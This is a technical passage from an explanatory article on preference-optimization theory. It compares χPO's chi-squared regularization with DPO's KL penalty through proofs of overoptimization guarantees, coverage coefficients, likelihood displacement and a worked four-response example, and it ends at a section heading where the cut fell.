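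A very small γ can do more harm than the theorem might suggest. When the logarithm has little weight, the policy can express a low reward only by making a response's probability extremely small. Suppose nearly all of the reference policy's responses have a reward of 1, one has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. With γ = 1, the best policy shrinks the bad response's probability by a factor of about e⁹, or 8,000. With γ = 0.01, the factor is about e⁹⁰⁰. The theorem assumes that the model can represent this policy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that γ affects both this assumption and the range of the implicit rewards, so the theorem may not capture all of γ's practical effects.

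### What changes during training

Suppose β = 0.05, the rejected response still has a density ratio of 1, and the policy needs a margin of 2 to match an 88% human preference. Let z⁺ be the chosen response's density ratio. In DPO, log z⁺ must reach 2/0.05 = 40, so the chosen response has to become about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely. In χPO, z⁺ + log z⁺ must reach 41, because the rejected response has a link value of 1, so the chosen response has to become only about 37 times as likely. If the response has 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly, DPO makes each token 22% more likely and χPO makes each one 1.8% more likely.

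The gradient shows how training gets there. If the log-probability of a response rises by a small amount δ, its implicit reward rises by βδ in DPO and by β(1 + z)δ in χPO. For a pair inside the clipping range, the gradient of the loss is therefore

- DPO: −β · w · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]
- χPO: −β · w · [(1 + z⁺) ∇log π(y⁺) − (1 + z⁻) ∇log π(y⁻)]

where w = σ(−margin) is the chance, according to the policy, that a person would pick the rejected response. At the start of training every ratio is 1, so the first step of χPO is the same as a step of DPO with twice the β.

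The restraint in χPO comes from w, even though the factor of 1 + z pushes a chosen response harder the more likely that response has become. At a ratio of 37, making the chosen response another 1% more likely adds 0.019 to the margin in χPO and only 0.0005 in DPO. The margin therefore reaches its target after a modest change in the policy, and the push fades as w shrinks. However, a few responses with large ratios can dominate an update. Huang and colleagues saw some instability from this and used an altered link function in their experiments.

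### Both responses can still become less likely

The factor 1 + z also applies to the rejected response. If training has made that response ten times more likely, χPO pushes it down with a factor of 11. As its ratio falls toward zero, the factor approaches 1, the value DPO uses, so χPO does no more than DPO to keep a response's probability from falling. If the chosen response stays at a ratio of 1 and the policy reaches the margin of 2 only by making the rejected response less likely, DPO has to reduce the rejected response's probability by a factor of e⁴⁰ and χPO by a factor of e³⁹.

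This is reasonable for coverage, because reward errors cause harm on responses that the policy gives more often. But probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that the responses in the dataset lose goes to responses outside it. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one, which the literature calls *likelihood displacement*. The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin.

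Pipano and colleagues studied how the choice of f affects displacement. They first proved that the same loss also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses that appear in the dataset for a given prompt. This objective is poor because, if a response outside the dataset has an estimated reward at least as high as those inside it, the policy can move probability to that response without reducing the estimated reward or incurring a penalty. The best policy therefore lowers the probabilities of the dataset's responses at least until their density ratios reach the point where f is smallest.

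For KL, z log z is smallest at z = 1/e, so the best policy under this second objective leaves every response in the dataset with at most 37% of its original probability. The mixed penalty is smallest where z + log z = 0, at about z = 0.57. On this analysis, χPO should suffer less displacement than DPO, but it doesn't prevent it entirely, because that would require the minimum to be at 1 or above. Pure chi-squared has its minimum at exactly 1, so the displacement comes from the KL term. A smaller γ reduces it, and at γ = 0.1 the minimum is at 0.91.

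The argument describes optimal policies, not the path that training takes. Pipano and colleagues proved that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary for avoiding displacement, but not that it is sufficient. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(z) = ½(log z)², which has its minimum at 1 and still allows the DPO step. However, this function grows far more slowly than KL at large density ratios, so the coverage argument for chi-squared does not apply to it. At z = 1000 it equals about 24, compared with about 6,900 for z log z and 499,000 for ½(z − 1)².

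## What does the guarantee against overoptimization say, and why does it hold?

Huang and colleagues proved that χPO's policy earns almost as much true reward as any policy that the preference data cover well. The proof uses two facts from the preceding sections. A chi-squared penalty measures how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes, and χPO's link function puts that penalty into an ordinary preference loss.

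### The theorem

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and let π̂ be the policy that minimizes the χPO loss. The theorem limits the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is a *comparator policy*, meaning any policy we would like to match. It rests on four assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R_max.
- The reference policy π_ref generated both responses in every pair.
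- The *policy class* Π, the set of policies that the network can represent, contains the best policy under the true reward and the mixed penalty at the chosen β.
- For every policy in Π, the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than a number V_max.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n comparisons, every comparator satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ s · √(C^π*) + β · C^π* + s²/β,

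where s = V_max · e^(2·R_max) · √(log(|Π|/δ) / n).

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The theorem covers finite classes for simplicity, and standard methods extend it to infinite ones. The quantity s is roughly the typical error in the estimated reward gap between two responses from π_ref. It halves when the number of comparisons quadruples.

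The first term, s · √(C^π*), comes from misjudging the comparator's responses. The second, β · C^π*, is the *bias*, the reward lost because the penalty restricts the policy. The third, s²/β, is the *overoptimization error*, which grows as the penalty weakens. For a given comparator, setting β = s/√(C^π*) makes all three terms equal, and the bound is then proportional to s · √(C^π*). To get within ε of the comparator, χPO needs on the order of C^π*/ε² comparisons, multiplied by factors that are the same for every comparator.

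If a policy answers as π_ref does but gives only the best quarter of π_ref's responses to each prompt, each of those responses becomes four times as likely. The policy's coverage coefficient is therefore 4, however long the responses are. With enough data for a coefficient of 4, χPO's responses should be about as good on average as those in that best quarter. Matching the best 1% means a coefficient of 100, which requires 25 times as many comparisons as matching the best quarter.

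For a fixed β, the bound holds for all comparators at once, so we can use whichever one gives the strongest guarantee. The reference policy is a comparator with a coefficient of 1, so π̂ can never be much worse than π_ref. Another useful comparator improves on π_ref for prompts where the data cover good responses and matches it on all other prompts.

### One policy's coverage or every policy's

This kind of guarantee, called *single-policy concentrability*, requires an amount of data that depends only on the comparator's coverage. Under *all-policy concentrability*, the amount depends on the largest coverage coefficient in the policy class.

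Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, s² is 0.0001, and the comparator's coefficient is 4, but another policy in the class has a coefficient of one million. An all-policy bound is about √(10⁶ × 0.0001) = 10, which is useless because no policy can fall short by more than 1. The χPO bound at the best β is 0.06. A more flexible network makes the all-policy bound even larger, since it can represent more policies that concentrate on responses missing from the data.

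Huang and colleagues treat single-policy concentrability as showing that a method is robust to poor coverage, and they cite earlier results in which DPO's data requirement depends on concentrability for all policies. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy concentrability as both necessary and sufficient for offline learning with a KL penalty, so the property is not specific to chi-squared penalties. That paper and the work of Zhao and colleagues measure performance by the regularized objective, whereas χPO's guarantee is about true reward.

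### The proof

Minimizing the χPO loss amounts to maximum likelihood over the implicit rewards of the policies in Π. By the third assumption, one of these implicit rewards has the true reward gaps between responses. The squared error in the fitted policy's preference probabilities is then on the order of log(|Π|/δ)/n, by a standard result on maximum likelihood. Converting probabilities back to rewards gives a mean squared error of about s² for the reward gap between two responses from π_ref. This accuracy applies only to the reference policy's responses, as it does for a reward model before overoptimization begins.

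The next step brings in the penalty. Let r̂ be the implicit reward of π̂, and let

Ĵ(π) = E_π[r̂] − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

be the mixed objective under that reward. Huang and colleagues show in their Lemma 5.2 that π̂ itself maximizes Ĵ. At the optimum, as before, the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every response. At π̂ both equal β · φ(z), so the difference is always zero. Since Ĵ is concave, no other policy scores higher.

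This holds for any policy that gives every response some probability, including one halfway through training. DPO's policy likewise maximizes the KL-regularized objective under its own implicit reward. So χPO gets the benefit of a chi-squared penalty without reinforcement learning, and π̂ scores at least as well on Ĵ as any comparator, even one outside the policy class.

Because Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*), we can split the shortfall into two parts:

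J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the objective undervalues the comparator, and the second is how much it overvalues the learned policy. Preferences determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the proof measures every value relative to that of π_ref. This leaves the sum of the two brackets unchanged.

In the first bracket, the reward error contributes at most s · √(C^π*), by the inequality that bounds reward errors under another policy using those under π_ref. The penalty on the comparator adds at most a constant times β · C^π*. These two bounds are the first two terms of the theorem.

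The second bracket is where overoptimization would show up. Applying the same inequality to π̂ gives an error of up to s · √(C^π̂), and nothing so far limits C^π̂. But here the objective subtracts the penalty. Dropping the KL part, which can only help, leaves at most

s · √(C^π̂) − β · (C^π̂ − 1)/2.

The error grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient and the penalty grows in proportion to it, so the penalty eventually wins. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.005, and leaving out constant factors:

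| Coverage coefficient of π̂ | Largest reward error | Chi-squared penalty | Error minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,500 | −2,490 |

The difference is never more than s²/(2β) + β/2, which is 0.0125 here. The first part is the theorem's third term, and the second is absorbed into the bias term. If training ended at a policy with a coefficient of 100, its true reward would be higher than its score, so an overestimated reward could not be the reason it was selected. A KL penalty with the same β could subtract at most β · log C^π̂, which is 0.07 in the last row, where the possible error is 10.

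Little in this argument depends on the details of χPO. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same steps to get a single-policy guarantee for a variant of DPO that also learns from numerical ratings. Huang and colleagues say the method also works for a family of penalties between KL and chi-squared, though the error then shrinks more slowly as the amount of data grows.

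### Choosing β

With a squared error s² of 0.0001 and a comparator whose coverage coefficient is 4, the best β is 0.01/2 = 0.005. Each term is then 0.02. A β ten times larger or smaller nearly quadruples the total:

| β | Error on the comparator | Bias | Overoptimization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.222 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.222 |

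Because s shrinks as data accumulate, the best β does too, and four times as many comparisons call for half the β.

In practice nobody can compute this β, because it depends on the coverage coefficient of a good policy, which is what training is meant to find. We can instead ignore coverage and set β = s. The three terms then become s · √(C^π*), s · C^π* and s, so the bound grows with the coefficient itself rather than its square root. At a coefficient of 4 this hardly matters, since the total rises from 0.06 to 0.07. At a coefficient of 100 the total rises from 0.3 to 1.11, which makes the bound useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The data requirement rises from C^π*/ε² to (C^π*)²/ε².

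Huang and colleagues also prove that, when the policies come from a class of bounded reward functions, a single value of β achieves the better bound for all comparators at once. They don't know how to find that value from data, because it depends on the true rewards and on the coverage of every policy. Held-out comparisons are of limited help, for the same reason they can miss overoptimization. A developer would probably have to try several values and collect fresh judgments of the results.

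### Does bounding V_max assume good coverage from the start?

An obvious objection is that the fourth assumption already seems to imply all-policy coverage, which would undermine the claim that the theorem needs only single-policy coverage. If implicit rewards never differ by more than V_max, then no density ratio can exceed 1 + V_max/β, by the same argument that limited the ratios of χPO's optimal policy. Every policy in the class then has a coverage coefficient of at most 1 + V_max/β.

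Huang and colleagues reply that the assumption is not restrictive in principle, because the policy that χPO aims for satisfies the limit with V_max no greater than 2·R_max. We could therefore remove every policy that violates the limit and still keep the one we want. If we start from reward functions with values between 0 and R_max and convert each into a policy through χPO's link function, the limit holds automatically, though knowing that rewards are bounded does not make them easy to learn.

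DPO's optimal policy, however, can have a density ratio of e^(R_max/β), which is e²⁰⁰ at R_max = 1 and β = 0.005. Any policy class that contains it has very poor worst-case coverage, and raising β enough to fix that would create a large bias.

The theorem is also stronger than what the assumption implies directly. Suppose V_max = 2. At β = 0.005, every coverage coefficient is at most 401, and putting that number into an all-policy bound gives an error of about √(401 × 0.0001) = 0.2, compared with 0.06 from the theorem. Tuning β doesn't remove this difference, because a smaller β lowers the bias but loosens the limit on coverage. Even with the best β, the error from the all-policy bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), while the theorem's shrinks like n^(−1/2), so 100 times as much data reduces them by factors of 4.6 and 10, respectively.

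I find it hard to fault the mathematics in this reply, but its argument is weak where it moves from "we could delete those policies" to an actual network.

Ordinary training does not restrict a language model's implicit rewards to a narrow range. If β is 0.05 and the model makes one response 17,000 times as likely, that response has an implicit reward of about 850. The bound grows in proportion to V_max, and the data requirement grows with the square of V_max.

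Huang and colleagues suggest measuring V_max and controlling it by clipping, but they caution in the appendix that clipping each policy's implicit rewards could remove the optimal policy from the class, because those rewards contain an unknown constant for each prompt. Limiting the differences between rewards would avoid this problem but require checking every pair of responses. The clip in the χPO loss instead keeps V_max out of the first step of the proof, where the loss compares reward gaps. Lemma 5.2 holds only for the unclipped reward, so the proof also shows that the clip rarely takes effect for responses from π_ref, and that the error is at most V_max each time it does.

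The paper's appendix also gives a method, χ²-RLHF, that avoids V_max. It trains a separate reward model, whose output is easy to keep between 0 and R_max, and then optimizes a policy by reinforcement learning. The penalty replaces the density ratio π/π_ref with π/(π_ref + ηπ), where η is a small constant, so the ratio can never exceed 1/η. Its guarantee has R_max in place of V_max, plus one error term that shrinks with the number of unlabelled prompts, which are easy to collect, and another for imperfect optimization. But χ²-RLHF requires the separate reward network and the sampling that DPO and χPO were designed to avoid.

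### The exponential factor and the constants

The factor e^(2·R_max) in s is 7.4 when R_max is 1 and 22,026 when R_max is 5. The number of comparisons required grows with the square of this factor, so raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies the requirement by about 9 million, before counting any change in V_max. A reward gap of 5 is realistic. It means that people prefer the better response 99.3% of the time, as they might when one answer to a simple question is right and the other is wrong.

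The factor comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Raising a reward gap from 0 to 1 moves the preference rate from 50% to 73%, which a modest number of comparisons will reveal. Raising it from 5 to 6 moves the rate only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so a large error in the reward is hard to detect from the choices.

Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the model. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that online training can avoid it. Their algorithm compares new responses with those of a policy that it updates at intervals. This makes the two responses closer in quality, where the preference curve is steep enough to be informative, so the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with R_max. An offline learner cannot do this because π_ref has already produced both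 responses.

Even offline, the proof uses a looser bound than necessary when it converts errors in preference probability into errors in reward. At R_max = 5, the worst case within the clipping range is a true reward gap of 5 and an estimated gap of 10. The preference rates for these two gaps differ by 0.66 percentage points, so the conversion multiplies the error by at most about 750. The proof uses a multiplier of about 880,000. A tighter bound would still be exponential in R_max, but with a smaller exponent.

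The other constants are also large. Suppose R_max = 1, V_max = 2, the comparator has a coefficient of 4, the class contains one billion policies, and the allowed chance of failure is 5%. The explicit version of the theorem then requires nearly 10 billion comparisons to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. With 100,000 comparisons, its formula gives a β of about 5, far above the 0.01 to 0.1 usual for DPO. At that β, no response could become more than 1.2 times as likely as under the reference policy.

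One billion policies is also a tiny class for a neural network. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion instead of 21. Counting policies this way gives bounds too loose to be useful for almost any large network, including ones that learn well. The theorem shows how the error depends on coverage and β, but it cannot be used to predict how many comparisons a particular model needs.

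### How large are coverage coefficients for language models?

The coverage coefficient compares whole responses, so small differences between the comparator and π_ref at each token multiply. Suppose that at each step π_ref chooses between two equally likely tokens, and the comparator chooses them 61% and 39% of the time. The coefficient for one token is then about 1.05. Over 200 independent tokens it is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, although the KL divergence is only 5. Matching this comparator would take more than 4,000 times as many comparisons as matching one with a coefficient of 4.

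The guarantee gets weaker if the comparator always gives one particular response. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the sequence-level coefficient of the best response as the product of its token-level coefficients. Each token-level coefficient is one over the probability that π_ref assigns to the right next token. If that probability is 90% at every step, the coefficient for 200 tokens is about 1.4 billion. The paper shows that a form of beam search, which builds a response token by token and discards weak beginnings, can mostly avoid this growth. But the result assumes that the best response is also the most likely one under π_ref at every stage of writing it.

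Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that coverage also limits methods that pick a response at inference time using samples from π_ref and an imperfect reward model, so the dependence on coverage is not just a weakness of the χPO proof. For any such method, there are cases where the shortfall is at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), where C is the comparator's coefficient and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. With C = 17,000 and ε² = 0.0001, this lower bound is 0.33.

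Still, long responses do not always mean poor coverage. The policy that gives the best quarter of π_ref's responses has a coefficient of 4 at any length, because it makes one choice about the whole response rather than 200 independent ones. So the useful question is how often π_ref already gives responses as good as the ones we want. Huang, Block and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that, on standard tasks, language models give such responses often enough for sampling many responses to help.

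A few very large density ratios can also make the coefficient large even when π_ref covers most of the policy's responses well. In the earlier example of a policy that gives a one-in-a-billion response 1% of the time and otherwise follows π_ref, the coefficient is about 100,000, but 99% of the policy's responses are well covered. Since the theorem allows any comparator, we can use a trimmed version of this policy, which draws a new response from π_ref whenever the original would give one with a ratio of N or more. The trimmed comparator has a coefficient of at most N + 1. If the original gives such responses with probability q, trimming lowers its expected reward by at most q · R_max. For example, if only 5% of a comparator's responses have a ratio of 100 or more, trimming them lowers its expected reward by at most 0.05 · R_max, however large its original coefficient was.

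Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the share q the *coverage profile* in *The Coverage Principle*. They trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task and compared each model with the distribution that produced its training data. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not grow. This is encouraging, but comparing a pretrained model with its data differs from comparing a chat model with a better version of itself.

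There seems to be no published measurement of the coverage coefficient itself for a chat model. We can't measure it for an ideal comparator, because nobody knows the comparator's probabilities. For a trained policy, we can compute the density ratio of any response and average over samples, but the average depends on rare responses that a small sample will probably miss. In the one-in-a-billion example, fifty samples from the policy would contain no rare response 60% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 1.

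## Does KL regularization fail where chi-squared succeeds?

χPO's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy we compare it with. Nobody has proved the same for DPO in general, but that might only mean that nobody has found the right proof. Huang and colleagues address this with a problem small enough to solve exactly. In it, both methods learn the same wrong reward function and end up with very different policies.

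### Four responses and ten comparisons

The problem has one prompt and four possible responses. The reference probabilities depend on the number of comparisons n, and for n = 10 they are:

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. Ten comparisons contain twenty responses, and the chance that none of them is rare is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case, both functions fit the data equally well, so maximum likelihood could return either. We suppose that the learner picks the wrong one.

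DPO's policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. At β = 0.1, the weights are:

- Common: 0.5 · e⁵ = 74.2
- Rare, good: 0.05 · e⁰ = 0.05
- Rare, bad: 0.05 · e¹⁰ = 1101.3
- Poor: 0.4 · e⁰ = 0.4

They add up to 1176, so DPO gives the bad response 93.7% of the time and the common one 6.3%. DPO's average true reward is about 0.063 · 0.5, or 0.03.

For χPO, we solve z + log z = (r̂ − λ)/β for each response and adjust λ until the probabilities sum to one. This happens at λ = 0.318:

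| Response | (r̂ − λ)/β | Density ratio z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.82 | 1.45 | 72.3% |
| Rare, good | −3.18 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 6.82 | 5.17 | 25.9% |
| Poor | −3.18 | 0.04 | 1.6% |

χPO's true reward is 0.723 · 0.5 + 0.002 · 1, or about 0.36. The reference policy earns 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.30, so χPO improves on it slightly, while DPO loses nearly all the reward.

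Always giving the good rare response would earn 1, but that policy has a coverage coefficient of 20, and the data contain no information about it. The sensible comparator is the policy that always gives the common response, which earns 0.5 and has a coefficient of 2. χPO earns 0.14 less than this comparator, and DPO earns 0.47 less.

### Is the same β a fair comparison?

The same β restrains DPO much less than it restrains χPO, so the comparison at β = 0.1 flatters χPO. Here are the true rewards at other values, with the same wrong reward estimate:

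| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.364 |
| 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.373 |
| 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.56 | 0.335 | 0.329 |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.317 |

DPO does best at about β = 0.56 and χPO at about 0.14, and at those values χPO leads by only 0.04. At β = 1, DPO is slightly ahead. χPO can also overoptimize, and at β = 0.05 it does worse than the reference policy. But a badly chosen β hurts χPO much less than DPO, which matters because nobody can compute the best value in advance.

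DPO runs into trouble when the bad response becomes as likely as the common one, which happens at e^(1/(2β)) = n, or β = 1/(2 log n). For ten comparisons, this threshold is 0.217. Huang and colleagues show that when β is below the threshold, DPO's shortfall against the common response does not shrink as n grows.

But the threshold is easy to avoid in this example. If we double it and set β = 1/log n, the bad response and the poor response each have about 1/√n of the common response's weight. DPO's shortfall is then about 1/√n, the same rate the theorem guarantees for χPO. With 10,000 comparisons, DPO's shortfall is 0.0098. χPO does better than its guarantee, with a shortfall of about 0.0004 at β = 0.05. But since DPO also achieves 1/√n here, we can't conclude from this example that DPO lacks such a guarantee.

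### A second prompt makes large β costly

Proposition A.1 in the paper's appendix rules out this workaround by adding a second prompt, which comes up as often as the first. The reference probabilities are the same, but now the common response has a small reward ζ and the other three have zero reward. Both reward functions are identical on this prompt, so the learner only has to act on the small difference in reward, but a large β prevents that.

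The proof sets ζ = log 2/(2 log n) and considers two ranges of β:

1. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO gives the bad response too often on the first prompt. Its average shortfall over the two prompts is at least 1/16.
2. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), then ζ/β is at most log 2, so on the second prompt DPO can at most double the odds of the common response. Those odds start at 1 to 1, so DPO gives the common response at most two thirds of the time and loses at least ζ/3.

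DPO's shortfall is therefore at least a constant divided by log n, whatever β we choose, while χPO's is at most a constant divided by √n when its β is proportional to 1/√n.

Halving 1/√n takes four times as many comparisons, while halving 1/log n requires squaring the number, for example from a thousand to a million. With a million comparisons, DPO's smallest possible average shortfall on this problem is about 0.006, at β of roughly 0.07, and χPO's is about 0.00006, at β = 0.001.

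Still, 1/log n goes to zero, so the proposition does not show that DPO fails to converge. Huang and colleagues make the same point for large β. The reward ζ also shrinks as n grows, so the hard problem is different for each dataset size. This is normal for worst-case lower bounds, but it means the proposition does not show that DPO's error on one fixed problem shrinks as slowly as 1/log n. If ζ is fixed in this construction, the error shrinks faster. The proposition does rule out a theorem for DPO as general as χPO's.

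The proof's tie-breaking assumption is also questionable. It assumes *adversarial tie-breaking*, meaning that the learner resolves the tie in the worst way. If the learner instead flips a coin in the one-prompt example at β = 0.1, DPO earns 0.03 when the coin picks the wrong reward function and 0.97 when it picks the right one, for an average of 0.50. χPO earns 0.36 or 0.62, for an average of 0.49. DPO therefore does no worse than χPO on average in this example, though its reward depends far more on the coin flip.

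The proposition is about the probability of a bad outcome, and breaking ties with a coin flip only halves that probability. We can also easily change the example so that guessing is bad on average. If we split the probability of the rare responses among ten responses and make only one of them good, a guess is right one time in ten. So I don't think the result depends much on how ties are broken, but the average loss in the original example does.

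### Does adding a supervised loss fix DPO?

A popular way to make DPO more conservative is to add a supervised term to its loss, which raises the probability of responses known to be reasonable, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives this combined loss from a pessimistic algorithm and proves a guarantee for it. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee does not extend to general reward classes. They dispute one step in the derivation, and the four-response example shows how that step fails.

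For each policy, the original algorithm picks a reward function that fits the data well but makes the policy look bad. It then chooses the policy that scores best under the reward function picked for it, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref.

In the example, both reward functions fit the data equally well. If a policy favours one rare response, the opponent picks the function that gives that response a reward of 0. The learner does best by treating the two rare responses alike, as though each had a reward of 0.5. At β = 0.1, it chooses the common response 83% of the time and each rare response 8.3% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.50, well above χPO's 0.36.

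Liu and colleagues proved that, for general reward classes, this algorithm's shortfall in true reward against any comparator policy shrinks like 1/√n, with a bound that depends on how well the data cover that policy. Its only divergence penalty is KL, with β = 1/√n. A KL penalty is therefore compatible with a strong guarantee on true reward, as long as something else provides the pessimism.

However, this contest is hard to run with a language model, because it requires finding a separate worst-case reward function for each candidate policy. The practical method instead chooses a single reward function first, taking into account how much the best policy could gain under it, and then returns the best policy for that function. This reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus a supervised loss, which is as easy as training with DPO.

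Reversing the order does not change the answer if the reward class is *convex-like*. Roughly, this means that for any two reward functions in the class and any weighting of them, some function in the class does at least as well as their weighted average on the algorithm's objective under every policy. Linear reward models satisfy this condition, and Liu and colleagues assume it explicitly.

The four-response class fails the condition because it contains only two functions and nothing between them. The learner therefore has to choose one of the two. Their policies differ only in that the rare responses are swapped, and π_ref gives both rare responses the same probability, so the supervised term has the same value for both policies. This is also true if the term uses the preferred responses in the dataset, since neither rare response appears there. However much weight we put on the supervised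 loss, the method can return the same policy as DPO, with a true reward of 0.03. Proposition A.1 covers the combined loss as well as plain DPO.

If we add the even blend of the two reward functions to the class, the learned policy earns 0.50 again. The blend gives each rare response a reward of 0.5 and fits the data as well as the two original functions do. The supervised term favors the blend because it leaves less to gain by moving away from π_ref. Plain DPO would still have a tie and could still select the wrong function.

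How much this example matters in practice depends on whether neural networks are more like the class with the blend or the one without it. Huang and colleagues call the convexity assumption unrealistic because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of any single network of the same size. They are right about exact convexity, but a large network can probably come close to many such averages, and in this example one average is enough. The proposition shows that the supervised loss has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the loss fails in practice. Liu and colleagues report that the supervised loss beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, when they followed the training recipes of two open Zephyr models.

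### Why preferred responses become less likely

The example also offers an explanation of likelihood displacement. The dataset contains only the common and the poor response. At β = 0.1, DPO cuts the probability of the common response from 50% to 6.3% and that of the poor one from 40% to 0.03%. Both become less likely because an unseen response has a higher estimated reward. χPO raises the probability of the common response to 72%.

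Huang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted reward class, which forces the learner to extrapolate. Each of the two available functions gives one of the rare responses a reward of 1, so whichever function the learner picks, it assigns a high reward to a response outside the data. With a small β, that reward produces a large shift in probability.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation, based on how the network represents the responses. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, averaged over ten runs, and the answers that gained probability included "No" and "Never". They theorize that when two responses have similar internal representations, an update that lowers the probability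 of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the preferred one.

Displacement can be harmful. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many pairs both responses were refusals, so when they lost probability, harmful answers could become more likely. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar representations prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other papers that attribute displacement to similar responses within a pair, though they measure similarity in different ways. It says displacement also hurts in mathematics and reasoning, because only a few responses to such a problem are correct.

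Other experiments support parts of both accounts. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average probability of preferred responses fell on both training and test data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed that when both responses in a pair become less likely, probability moves to responses outside the dataset. Neither finding shows whether an overestimated reward or a shared representation causes this shift.

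A chi-squared penalty addresses the first cause more directly than the second. It limits how much probability an overrated response can gain, which is why χPO avoids the failure in the example. But χPO's first training step has the same direction as DPO's, so similar representations should cause the same drag, at least early in training.

### KL with an explicit uncertainty estimate

DPO fails in the four-response example because it relies on a reward estimate for a response that is not in the data. The KL penalty works well once we stop overrating that response. If we keep the penalty and β = 0.1 but pessimistically lower the estimate from 1 to 0, the policy gives the common response 99.3% of the time and earns 0.497.

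Zhao and colleagues analyse an algorithm of this kind for problems with numerical rewards, and they extend the analysis to comparisons. It has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the data by least squares.
2. Lower the estimate for each response by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. This amount depends on how far two reward functions in the class can disagree about the response when they nearly agree on the data.
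3. Put the lowered rewards into the usual KL formula, π_ref · exp(r̂/β), and rescale.

In the four-response example, the two functions disagree only about the rare responses, so only those estimates fall.

The algorithm needs on the order of D²/(βε) samples, times a factor for the complexity of the reward class, to get within ε of the best possible regularized objective. Here D² is the average uncertainty of the best regularized policy's responses. Earlier analyses of KL regularization required either coverage of every policy or on the order of 1/ε² samples.

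Pessimism reduces the coverage that the proof requires. The shortfall in the regularized objective is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under some policy between the learned one and the best one. An ordinary estimate can be too high, so this intermediate policy might concentrate on an overrated response, and ruling that out would require good coverage of every policy. A pessimistic estimate is never too high, so the mean squared error is largest under the best policy, and good coverage of that policy is enough.

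Without pessimism, KL regularization can need much more data when β is small. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* lists a result for a KL method that learns from preferences without pessimism. The method's error also shrinks like 1/n, but the bound contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. This is only an upper bound, but it is consistent with the four-response example, where DPO does well at β = 1 and badly at β = 0.1. For decisions that take several steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves 1/ε rates for a KL-regularized form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and proposes versions with and without pessimism. These results are for problems small enough to list every state and action.

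With chi-squared regularization, about 1/(βε) samples are enough regardless of coverage, and Zhao and colleagues need no uncertainty estimate. This is because the shortfall in the regularized objective is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under π_ref, and ordinary fitting already makes that error small. The result holds for any penalty whose function f is *strongly convex*, meaning that its second derivative stays above some positive number. This includes the mixed penalty in χPO, whose second derivative is 1 + 1/z.

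An experiment tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with two reference policies. One chose digits uniformly, and the other chose the digit 0 more than half the time. Under KL regularization, the choice of reference policy made a considerable difference until the dataset was large, while under chi-squared regularization the difference disappeared quickly.

### Why the two sets of results agree

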